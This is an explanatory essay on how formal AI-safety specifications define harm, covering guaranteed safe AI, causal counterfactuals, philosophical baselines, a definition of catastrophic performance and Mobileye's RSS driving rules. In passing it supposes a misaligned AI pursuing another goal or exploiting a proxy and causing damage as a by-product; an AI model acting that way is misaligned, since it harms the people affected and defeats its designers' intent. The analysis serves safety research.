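# Baselines and counterfactuals in formal definitions of harm for AI safety

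## What does a proof of AI safety prove, and where does harm enter it?

A formal definition of harm is a mathematical condition that classifies an action's effects as harmful or harmless. AI safety researchers need one if they want to prove, and not only test, that a system will do no harm. Most existing definitions are comparative, meaning that an outcome counts as a harm when it is worse than a baseline. The baseline may be the state of things before the action, what would have happened if the system had done nothing, or a level of welfare that people treat as normal. Some baselines are matters of record, but others are counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had something been different, which cannot be checked by observation. Moral philosophers and tort lawyers faced the choice of baseline well before AI researchers did.

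Within AI, the demand for a formal definition of harm comes most directly from a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the programme and set out its general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They start from the weakness of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only in the same operating conditions. If other drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars, that estimate may no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues instead want engineers to derive a guarantee from an explicit model.

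### World model, specification, verifier

The guarantee depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which behaviour or effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification in that world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

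One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and to accept those that are good for human health. The world model covers how molecular structure relates to disease. The proof must establish, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays under a conservative bound.

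In the formal version, the system is a policy π, a rule that turns everything it has observed and done so far into probabilities for its next action. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the exact probabilities. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, written ψ(π, *m*), which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if this number lies in a permissible range. Because the number depends only on the policy, the model and the specification, a proof about it applies to the real world only as far as the model fits that world and the specification captures what people care about.

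Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and they offer a simple calculation for the gap between model and world. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a proof that a policy meets its specification over *n* steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the policy will do so in reality. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over a hundred steps and 37 per cent over a thousand. Whether anyone can build good enough models of open-ended settings is disputed.

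No such formula covers the gap between the specification and what people want. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof belongs to verification, so it still holds if the specification omits something that matters.

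### Nothing bad happens

The simplest specifications contain no notion of harm. Computer scientists describe a system's behaviour by its traces. A trace is one possible sequence of states or actions, and a system in unpredictable surroundings has many of them. In formal methods, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens on any trace. The simplest version, in *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* (2010), designates one action as bad and counts a system as safe if none of its traces contains that action.

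The general definition of a safety property comes from the computer scientists Alpern and Schneider, who made an informal idea of Leslie Lamport's precise. As *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains, a finite opening stretch of a trace is enough to refute a safety property permanently. An inspector who had watched up to the accident could declare the property broken without seeing the rest of the trace. The inspector would also not need to know about other traces, which becomes important when harm is introduced.

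In the water tank example from *Parametric Systems* (2019), a fixed amount of water flows in at every step, and a controller opens a valve whenever the level is above an alarm mark. For illustration, the tank here overflows at 100 units, the alarm mark is at 70, 20 units flow in per step and the open valve lets out 30. These numbers fit the paper's constraints. The bad event is a level of 100 or more, and the proof that it never occurs starts from any level below 100. If the level is 70 or lower, the valve stays shut and the level rises by 20, to at most 90. If it is above 70, the valve opens and the level falls by 10, to below 90. The next level is below 100 in both cases, so by induction no trace that starts below the overflow mark ever reaches it.

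*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) models a tank in which water flows continuously and a controller picks a new flow at intervals of at most *t*. With the level at *x* and the maximum at *m*, the controller may let water in at a rate of no more than (*m* − *x*)/*t*, which would just fill the tank by the next decision. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this tank never overflows, but warn that "all bets are off" if the real system does not fit the model. If a storm raises the inflow of the step-by-step tank from 20 to 40, the water rises from 70 to 110 even with the valve shut, and spills. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a tank with a smaller inflow. Mitsch and Platzer's remedy is a monitor that compares the running system with the model and switches to a safe fallback action when the two differ.

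Designers have to choose the fallback carefully, because doing nothing is not always safe. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) says that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. This is true where a trace records only what the program does, but not for the tank, where an idle controller leaves the valve shut while water keeps coming in. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely disable while the car is in use. Once a specification covers the world as well as the program, inaction has consequences, and a definition of harm that uses inaction as its baseline has to account for them.

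### From an overflow to a person

Replacing "the level reaches 100" with "a human comes to harm" keeps the form of the sentence but introduces terms that need formal definitions before a proof can use them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss nearly the same example, the wish that an AI system never act in a way that might plausibly cause harm to a human. They write that turning this wish into a specification requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Neither definition is easy to give in general, but proposals exist, and Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one in an appendix.

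A safety specification has to single out the injuries that the AI system causes, because people fall ill and crash their cars on every realistic trace, whatever the system does. If it excluded all traces with an injured human, it would exclude every system, even one that was never switched on. An old idea is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. But the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes forty years of debate that have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this kind.

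Harm is also harder to define than a water level. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "a vague predicate" because people disagree in edge cases about whether someone has been harmed. They consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from an AI system. Many settings have measurable proxies for harm, but a proxy that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system is optimizing for it. For a system with one narrow task, engineers can often define safety in terms of that task, but a general-purpose assistant may need the broad notion of harm.

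Defining harm by final conditions probably has a worse problem than vagueness, which one can deal with by drawing a line somewhere, as the overflow mark does for the tank. Suppose a patient leaves hospital with one leg. Most people would say the operation helped if the surgeon removed the other leg to stop a cancer, but it was a terrible harm if the surgeon misread the chart and removed a healthy leg. The patient's final condition may be the same in both cases, so no line through final conditions, however sharp, will separate them.

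A harm specification can fall outside Alpern and Schneider's strict definition of a safety property, depending on its baseline. If the baseline is an earlier state, both sides of the comparison lie on one trace, and an inspector can check "nobody is worse off than at the start" by examining that trace. The comparison also requires a trace that never occurred if the baseline is what would otherwise have happened. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" in a broader sense and allow specifications that contain counterfactual queries.

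### Seeing, doing and imagining

The structural causal model is the usual tool for making such queries precise. It is a set of equations and background variables that determines what happens and what would happen under a different action. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition. The background variables get their values from outside the model, with known probabilities. Every other variable has an equation that computes its value from the background variables and variables earlier in the chain.

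Their running example has three such variables: whether a patient has high blood pressure, takes a certain drug, and survives. A background factor is natural resistance to the disease, which a quarter of patients have. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mostly to people who have it.

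In observational data from this population, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. The drug looks excellent because doctors gave it mostly to the people it suits.

Intervening gives a different result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that intervening on a variable means overriding its equation and leaving the other equations alone. If we replace the drug's equation with a constant so that everyone takes it, 25 per cent survive, compared with 40 per cent if no one takes it, so the drug is a bad policy for the whole population.

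A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened in the same case had something been different. For example, would the patients who died without the drug have lived had they taken it? The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) answers such questions in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means using what actually happened to revise one's view of the background variables. In this model, 98 per cent of the patients who died untreated turn out to lack the resistance. Action means setting the drug variable to "taken". Prediction means running the equations forward with the revised background. The patients without resistance still die and the few with it survive, so about 2 per cent would have lived. By the same method, roughly 90 per cent of the patients who lived without the drug would have died with it. Abduction connects the imagined case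 to the actual one. According to *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), the standard method assumes that both cases share the same background conditions.

A world model of the form that Dalrymple and colleagues define, which returns what may follow each action, can answer questions about interventions but not, in general, counterfactual ones. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a patient gets a treatment, and a second, hidden coin stands for everything else about the patient. In model A, the hidden coin alone decides whether the patient lives. In model B, it decides whether the patient is someone who lives only with the treatment or someone who lives only without it. Under either model, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients live, so no trial can distinguish the two. But if a patient takes the treatment and dies, that patient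 would have died anyway under model A and would have lived without the treatment under model B.

Whether the treatment harmed the patient depends on what the outcome is compared with. Under model B, the treatment left the patient worse off than no treatment would have, but under model A it did not. Under both models, the patient ended up worse off than before the treatment, having been alive then. If a better drug was available, the patient may also have ended up worse off than with that drug. The equations determine what follows from each setting of the treatment variable, but they don't specify whether to compare the outcome with one of those settings or with the patient's earlier state. Anyone who writes "harm" into a safety specification has to supply that standard of comparison.

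## Harm compared with what?

Whether an outcome counts as harm can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In a hypothetical case, a hospital patient has a health score of 60 out of 100 when an AI system takes over her care. Her illness would lower the score to 40 if nobody did anything. Ordinary nursing would raise it to 80, and the best treatment the system could give would raise it to 90. Under the system's care, her score ends at 50.

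Writers on harm and AI safety have used at least five baselines that could serve to judge this result.

| Baseline | The situation it refers to | Score | Verdict on the carer's 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | The patient just before the carer took over | 60 | Harm of 10 |
| Inaction | The carer is in place but does nothing | 40 | Benefit of 10 |
| No deployment | The hospital never installed the carer | 80 or 40 | Harm of 30 or benefit of 10 |
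| Ordinary practice | Competent nurses look after her | 80 | Harm of 30 |
| Best alternative | The carer does the best it could have done | 90 | Harm of 40 |

The score without deployment depends on whether nurses would otherwise be at her bedside. They would be if the hospital dismissed them to make room for the carer, but nobody would be there if it bought the carer because it could find no nurses. An absolute harm condition needs none of these comparisons, because it judges an outcome by its own features. If it sets a minimum score of 45, for example, the carer passes.

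These verdicts differ even if everyone agrees about the facts. With a perfect world model, a verifier could prove that the carer always leaves such patients 10 points better off than inaction would, and that it leaves them 30 points worse off than nurses would. Both proofs would be correct, but the manufacturer would probably advertise the comparison with inaction because it makes the carer look better.

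### Worse off than before

The earlier state is recorded, so an auditor can subtract 50 from 60. This baseline reflects what philosophers call the temporal or historical account, which says that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, writes that perhaps the account's biggest attraction is that it doesn't use counterfactuals, because counterfactual theories have had problems in other parts of philosophy.

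Immerman's counterexample resembles the case of the invented patient. A doctor's treatment slows the progress of someone's disease without stopping it, so he ends up worse off than before the treatment, although it did him good. Comparing his condition before and after mixes the effects of the disease with those of the treatment. Medical researchers avoid this by comparing patients who got a treatment with patients who did not, and Immerman concludes that a baseline should likewise hold outside factors constant. The AI carer also slowed a decline, reducing it from 20 points to 10. A specification that uses the earlier state as its baseline would forbid the AI's care even in a hospital with no nurses.

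One repair is to count only the worsening that an action causes, so the doctor would no longer count as doing harm. Immerman objects with a case in which a stranger pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The pedestrian was fine a moment earlier and the push causes a skinned knee, so even the repaired account implies that the rescuer does harm. The historical baseline still has defenders. *What it means for an event to harm* includes one in a causal account of harming, which assumes that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false.

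The temporal account can also miss harms. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) imagines Bob, who has a cold and will recover today unless someone warms the room, which would keep the germs alive for another day. Someone warms the room, and Bob seems to have suffered a harm even though his cold is no worse than before. Similarly, an AI carer could keep a curable patient equally ill for years, and a comparison with the patient's earlier state would never count this as harm.

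Rabenberg responds by extending the temporal account. He counts any decline in some aspect of a person's well-being as a harm to that person, as well as missing out on an improvement if this leaves the person badly off. A dying patient's decline is then a harm whatever caused it, so the account is too broad for a specification that has to single out the carer's own effects.

### Worse off than otherwise

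The most popular view among philosophers is the counterfactual comparative account, which is based on the idea that people should answer for the difference their actions make. *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (Hanna, 2015) gives a version in which an event harms someone overall if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not happen. That world is the imagined course of events without the event that departs least from the real one.

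The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended an influential version of the counterfactual account. In his rescue example, summarized in MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, someone breaks a drowning person's arm while pulling them out of the water. For Feinberg, the broken arm was not a genuine harm because the rescue outweighed it. Rabenberg prefers to count harms in each respect separately. If a drug cures your paralysed left hand but paralyses your right little finger, he thinks it benefits you greatly and also harms you. A single health score hides this disagreement because it combines the gains and losses. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) responds to five objections, including that the account leaves no room for harming people in the course of helping them.

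The account compares the invented patient's outcome with whatever would have happened without the carer's action, so it does not pick out one row of the table. She might have declined to 40, a nurse might have stepped in and brought her to 80, or something worse might have happened. In a much-discussed example by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight, who is in anger management, chokes a philosopher called Phil. If Knight had not choked Phil, he would have dismembered him. Phil is therefore better off than he would otherwise have been, and the account implies that the choking did not harm him.

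Suppose the AI carer's second choice had been an overdose that would have left the patient at 20. By the same reasoning, its actual treatment counts as a benefit of 30, and a worse second choice would have made the benefit larger. Hanna defends the account against cases of this kind, but de Villiers-Botha (2017) argues in *Harm* that the defence fails.

Immerman argues that a baseline should replace the action with something neutral. He proposes doing nothing to the person, which amounts to the inaction baseline. Knight now counts as harming Phil, who would have been fine if Knight had done nothing to him, and the doctor who slowed the disease does not count as harming anyone. Immerman adds that this fits how people talk. A police officer who says "I didn't do anything to him" is denying that he harmed someone, while an officer who says he was only doing what he was supposed to do seems to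 be making an excuse.

Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, found a gap in this proposal. In their example, Alexandra kicks Brianna fairly hard while singing her a song that gives her more pleasure than the kick gives her pain. Brianna would have been worse off if Alexandra had done nothing to her, so under the proposal the kick is harmless. Similarly, suppose an AI carer gives a patient fluids that raise her score by 25 and a wrong drug that lowers it by 15. She ends at 50, but would have been at 40 if the carer had done nothing. The wrong drug therefore did no harm compared with complete inaction, although it left her 15 points worse off than the same care without the drug.

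Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs, including one that judges a person's total effect on someone instead of each action. They find this one much less interesting because the philosophical debate is about which events harm people. An engineer who certifies a whole policy might be satisfied with judging the total effect, but would then have to accept an AI carer that makes up for its mistakes through its other actions.

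### Worse off than people may expect

In ordinary practice, people are thought to be entitled to a normal standard of treatment. A patient who reaches 50 in a hospital that normally gets such patients to 80 has a complaint, regardless of what would have happened to her without treatment. Immerman discusses a moral version, in which the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done what duty required and no more. This baseline works well for neglect. If an owner neglects a dog he would otherwise have abused, the neglect is a benefit on the counterfactual account but a harm compared with proper care.

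However, an obligatory act can still be harmful. Immerman imagines a parent who throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler. The parent is obliged to do this but still harms the dog. Using ordinary practice as the baseline has a related weakness, because a standard treatment that injures people would be compared with itself and so would not count as harmful. This baseline can also count help as harm. If ordinary practice would have brought the patient to 80, a carer that raised her from 60 to 75 would have harmed her by 5. Two formal definitions leave the choice of baseline to whoever applies them. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares the outcome with that of a default action, which may be no treatment, a placebo or standard clinical policy. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares it with a default utility, a level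 of welfare that people treat as normal.

The best available alternative is a suitable baseline for people who think that an agent should always do as much good as it can. If the carer could have brought the patient to 90, then every point below 90 is a loss. This is probably too demanding as a definition of harm. Rabenberg imagines one pill that would make him a baseball player for the Cubs and another that would make him one for the Cardinals, which he would find a far greater improvement. He asks a friend for the Cubs pill and gets it. He has missed the larger benefit, but it would be strange to say that his friend harmed him. This baseline also rises with an AI system's ability, which has the odd result that if two carers give identical treatment, the more capable one counts as doing more harm.

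### Harm without a comparison

Defining harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened is difficult when an action determines who will exist. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, considers a lax policy on radioactive waste that will cause burns, deformities and early deaths from cancer. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so the people who suffer from it would not have been born without it. None of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been, so under this definition the policy does not harm them.

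Harman concludes that an action can harm people simply by causing them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity. She accepts that a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix therefore harms the patient, but thinks the operation is permissible because the reasons for it are stronger. A specification that prohibited every harm in Harman's sense would forbid surgery, so it would also need criteria for when a harm is justified.

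Seana Shiffrin and Matthew Hanser have proposed other alternatives to the comparative accounts. Shiffrin identifies harm with a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. Rabenberg objects that mice can be harmed although they probably have no will, and that breaking an unconscious person's arm harms that person. Hanser treats harm as an event, either the loss of a basic good such as vision or intelligence or the prevention of a gain in one. Rabenberg argues that such a loss is just a decline from an earlier state. The baseball pills case counts against the idea that preventing a gain is always a harm.

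Accounts based on bad states have most difficulty with people who start out well off. In Hanser's example, a brain injury reduces a genius to average intelligence. Average intelligence is not a bad state, but the injury surely harmed the genius. Similarly, an AI carer that brought a patient from 95 down to 50 would leave the patient above a floor of 45. Harman suggests that the right comparison may be with a fixed standard, a healthy bodily state. A patient at 50 presumably falls short of that standard, but the injured genius does not, since average intelligence is normal for a human being. Harman offers only a sufficient condition for harm, though, so such cases show that it is incomplete, not false.

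### Doing without the concept

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley proposed that ethics should replace the concept of harm with less problematic ones. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble", in a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote. Rabenberg lists seven of Bradley's requirements for a theory of harm, including that it should fit the clear cases, explain what all harms have in common, and not presuppose that harming is wrong. According to de Villiers-Botha, Bradley thought the counterfactual account was the most plausible one available but fatally flawed, because it mishandles omissions and cases like Knight's.

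Norcross draws a less drastic conclusion. He holds that an act is only worse than one alternative and better than another, and that the context determines which alternative people have in mind when they call it a harm. The AI carer's treatment would be a harm in a conversation about nursing and a benefit in a conversation about empty wards. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account against this view. He objects, among other things, that it would let a speaker say that he truthfully called an act a harming yesterday, although it was not one. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that a radical proposal is bound to have strange implications. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, analyses harm as causing someone to be worse off, and he also builds a contrast into it.

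Other philosophers want to keep the concept of harm. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (Folland 2025) concludes that neither the claim that the concept is defective nor the claim that it is morally insignificant makes a good case for scepticism. Folland's earlier paper, *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023), however, rejects Neil Feit's attempt to save the counterfactual account by giving harm a smaller role in ethics. Beckers and colleagues answer Bradley with causal models, which they think can handle the disputed cases once someone specifies the default.

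Following Bradley's advice would change a safety specification less than one might expect. The hospital could replace "harm" with "no more than 10 points below ordinary nursing". That would end the arguments about what "harm" means, but the hospital would still have to choose ordinary nursing rather than inaction as the baseline.

### A scale for catastrophe

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy avoid the word "harm" and state their baseline openly. They wanted to separate the catastrophes that a misaligned AI might cause from results that are merely disappointing. They measure performance by expected return, the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The rewards represent the designer's true preferences. A system can do a lot of good and still fall short of the best achievable return, which theorists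 often use for comparison.

Marklund and colleagues start from the baseline value, which is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and human activity continues without it. Performance below this value is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, since even a robot that knocks over and breaks a vase falls below it. The baseline value marks where damage begins but provides no scale for measuring it, so the definition needs a second reference value.

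Marklund and colleagues use the orthogonal value as their baseline. This is the expected return of a course of events that has no connection with what the designer wants. Formally, this course of events is statistically independent of the reward function, and its probability distribution is the one with the shortest description as a computer program. They reject the worst possible outcome as a baseline because it represents what a capable and malicious agent would do. The usual worry about AI is that a system will pursue some other goal and cause terrible damage as a by-product, much as people who cut down a rainforest harm its animals without setting out to torture them.

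Write V∅ for the baseline value, V⊥ for the orthogonal value and η for a number between 0 and 1. A performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥).

The agent has eliminated the whole difference between the two reference values at η = 1, and half of it at η = 0.5.

The worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one best and one worst location, both placed at random. People have already brought the world close to the best location and would keep moving it closer without the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 reflects the good starting position and 3.7 the later improvements. The orthogonal value is zero, because a course of events unrelated to the two locations is as likely to pass near one as the other. A performance of 3.9, halfway between these two values, would therefore be 0.5-catastrophic.

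The grid example doesn't show why losing 7.8 points should count as a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues turn to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. They imagine a world of a billion cells and 440 kinds of block, where a human player has been building a city for a long time. Filling every cell at random takes only twelve symbols of Python code, not counting the standard opening and closing. They argue informally that no program this short could describe a city the designer would want, or one the designer would detest, such as a city of giant spiders. If so, the orthogonal value is far below the baseline value and far above the worst case. Marklund and colleagues concede that someone could construct a programming language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, but they regard such languages as pathological.

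The patient's scores can stand in for expected returns. Randomly rearranging the ward's contents would leave no living patient, so let the orthogonal value be 0. If the nurses would have stayed, the baseline value is 80, and a result of 50 is 0.375-catastrophic because it loses 30 of the 80 points. If there were no nurses, the baseline value is 40, and the same result is not even detrimental, since 50 is above 40. Because the definition concerns averages, a carer that cured many patients and killed a few could still score above the baseline value.

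## Can a specification simply list forbidden outcomes?

If a specification requires that no patient's score ever falls below 45, one patient at 44 violates it, however well the others do. A rule about the average score could be met even if a few patients died. The rule covering every patient is an absolute harm condition, so applying it doesn't require a baseline. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI often point to rules of this kind when critics doubt that anyone can write down what people value. They reply that a specification will usually mark which parts of the state space the system may enter. The state space is the set of all situations that the world model can represent. Marking its dangerous regions for one hospital or one machine is a much smaller job than describing human preferences.

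### The case for a list

Dalrymple and colleagues name several machines that engineers could specify in this way fairly soon, including a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time. For the synthesizer, the bad event is making a forbidden sequence. An inspector can look for that event in the machine's output record, so the requirement is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense, and the world model never has to evaluate a counterfactual. The manufacturer also cannot excuse a forbidden sequence by arguing that the customer would otherwise have bought it from a competitor.

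A system can also satisfy a list completely. Dalrymple and colleagues want this to be possible for every safety specification, because it reduces the pressure to keep optimizing. A system told to minimize harm always has a little more to do, and a capable one might do it in ways nobody wanted. A system told to keep everyone above a floor has nothing more to gain from that instruction once it has done so.

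The most ambitious version of the idea is Dalrymple's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". *Safety First* explains it as the guess that avoiding actively harmful outcomes is a separate and probably easier goal than getting an AI to do everything people want. As quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the hypothesis is that there is a set of features people can understand, that keeping all of them near zero is feasible, and that doing so makes humanity's survival very likely, but nobody has yet produced such a set.

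A synthesizer without a power supply would avoid every forbidden outcome on its list, so engineers also have to specify a task. They can pose a reach-avoid problem, in which a policy must reach a goal region of the state space without first entering a forbidden one. If G is the goal region and A is the region to avoid, a course of events succeeds when it reaches a state in G and no state up to that point lies in A.

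Suppose the patient with a score of 60 has to reach 80 without dropping below 45. Ordinary care raises her score by 5 points a day. An operation lowers it by 20 points on the first day and raises it by 45 on the second. Operating at once would take her to 40 and then to 85, so the specification forbids it, despite the good result. Ordinary care alone gets her to 80 in four days. The carer could do better by giving ordinary care for one day and then operating, which takes her to 65, then 45, then 90 on the third day.

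A verifier can find such plans by working backwards. It first marks every state in the goal region. It then marks every permitted state from which some treatment is sure to lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it can mark no more. A safe plan exists if the patient's starting state is marked. Where treatments have uncertain effects, the verifier computes a probability of success instead.

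### Four patients on the ward

The floor of 45 works for this patient, but not for one whose illness will bring her down to 40 whatever the carer does. No policy can meet the specification for her, so the verifier rejects careful nursing and deliberate poisoning alike. The hospital could excuse the carer whenever no available action would have kept the patient at 45, but that amounts to comparing the carer's treatment with the best alternative.

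Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more flexible device for self-driving cars, a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority. A car that has to break some rule can then break a less important one. The carer's rulebook could rank keeping the patient alive above keeping her at 45. This restores some guidance, but only by comparing the available actions with one another. The proof would show that the carer had no better option, but someone could still have been harmed.

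Another patient arrives with a score of 30, which violates the specification before the carer has done anything. If the hospital rewrites the rule to forbid only drops from above 45 to below it, the rule no longer covers him, and the carer may let his score drop from 30 to 10 or even cause the drop. The obvious fix is to add that nobody already below the floor may get worse. But this makes the patient's earlier state the baseline again, which wrongly counts a doctor who slows a disease without stopping it as harming the patient.

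The floor also ignores any loss that stops above it, such as a healthy patient's fall from 95 to 50. This is more serious when the system is optimizing for something else. If the carer has orders to save money, the specification gives it no reason to keep anyone at 95 when 46 is cheaper. A floor of 90 would protect the healthy patient but would be too demanding for the rest, most of whom may never reach it. A separate floor for each patient, say 10 points below their usual health, would treat them all fairly, but it would also be a baseline.

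Finally, suppose a visitor poisons a patient, whose score falls to 20. Under a rule that no patient's score on the ward may fall below 45, the carer is responsible for this. To guarantee compliance, it would need control over the visitors, the cooks and the other staff, which is far more than a hospital should want to give it. The hospital could limit the rule to drops in score that the carer causes, but then the rule would depend on counterfactuals again.

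The DNA synthesizer avoids all four difficulties. It can always refuse an order, it starts with no forbidden sequence in its output, every sequence is either on the list or not, and nobody else can produce its output without tampering with it. It avoids them because the list names things the machine itself might do, while the hospital's floor describes a person's condition, which many other things affect.

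A list of forbidden outcomes gives only a narrow guarantee. The guarantee does not cover a pathogen unknown to the people who wrote the list, or harmless-looking fragments that a customer joins together elsewhere. Critics of guaranteed safe AI accept that formal methods suit closed and well-understood settings, but they doubt that anyone could write a comparable list for a system that talks to people, where the dangers include exploiting human psychology.

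### No collision for which the car is to blame

Road traffic has two of the hospital's problems, since some collisions are unavoidable and other people cause many of them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway has no absolutely safe action, because any car around it might swerve into it. They write that a specification forbidding this position would amount to "staying in the parking lot".

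Their alternative, developed at the company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It replaces "no collision" with "no collision for which the car is to blame". The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns one interpretation of this duty into mathematics, starting from five rules of common sense:

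- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give and you do not take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter reading of the duty, under which a careful car must not affect other road users at all. To change lanes, it would have to wait for a gap so large that everyone else could carry on as they were. In effect, the baseline is how the other cars would move if undisturbed. The researchers rejected this reading because such a car would block traffic.

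For a single lane, the central quantity is the safe following distance. Let the rear car travel at speed *v* and the front car at speed *w*. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate *B*. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The rear car must keep a distance of

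d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the braking distance of the front car, which gives the rear car extra room.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of one second. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at no more than 8 m/s², the required gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance drops from 60.5 metres to about 40, and the required gap to about 36. A 45-metre gap is therefore too short if the rear car is assumed to brake at 4 m/s², but safe at 6 m/s².

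In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than this distance, and the rear car must then follow a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car stays within its limit and does not reverse. A collision can happen only in a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation begins at a moment when the gap is still just large enough. The safe distance is defined so that the proper response, started at that moment, prevents a collision. The same argument applies again when the gap becomes safe or the car sets off after a stop.

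Because each duty concerns a car's own driving, the designers can also keep the duties compatible. A car works out its proper response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. If RSS had also required cars to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at once. Junctions and merging lanes produce such conflicts, so RSS needs additional priority rules there.

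*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) took the proof further by modeling RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and formally proving that cars following the model do not collide along the direction of the road. It then compiled the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and used monitors to check whether simulated cars behaved as the model assumes.

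No proof of this kind can show that 8 m/s² is the right limit for the front car. If that car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. The rear car, 56.5 metres behind, then has 76.5 metres to stop but may need 81.5, so it can obey every rule and still crash. Under RSS's definitions, the front car is to blame because it braked harder than its proper response allows.

A larger value of *B* would cover more of these cases. If the rear car assumed nothing about the front car's brakes, it would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 81.5 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another.

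The 56.5 metres looks like an absolute limit but depends on an assumption about reasonable conduct. The model makes similar judgements throughout. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, RSS requires the car going the wrong way to brake harder. If a car rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind it, the common-sense view is that the car that rolled is to blame, although the other technically hit it from behind. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, calls RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. In the terms of the hospital example, RSS uses ordinary practice as its baseline and builds it into the constants of a formula.

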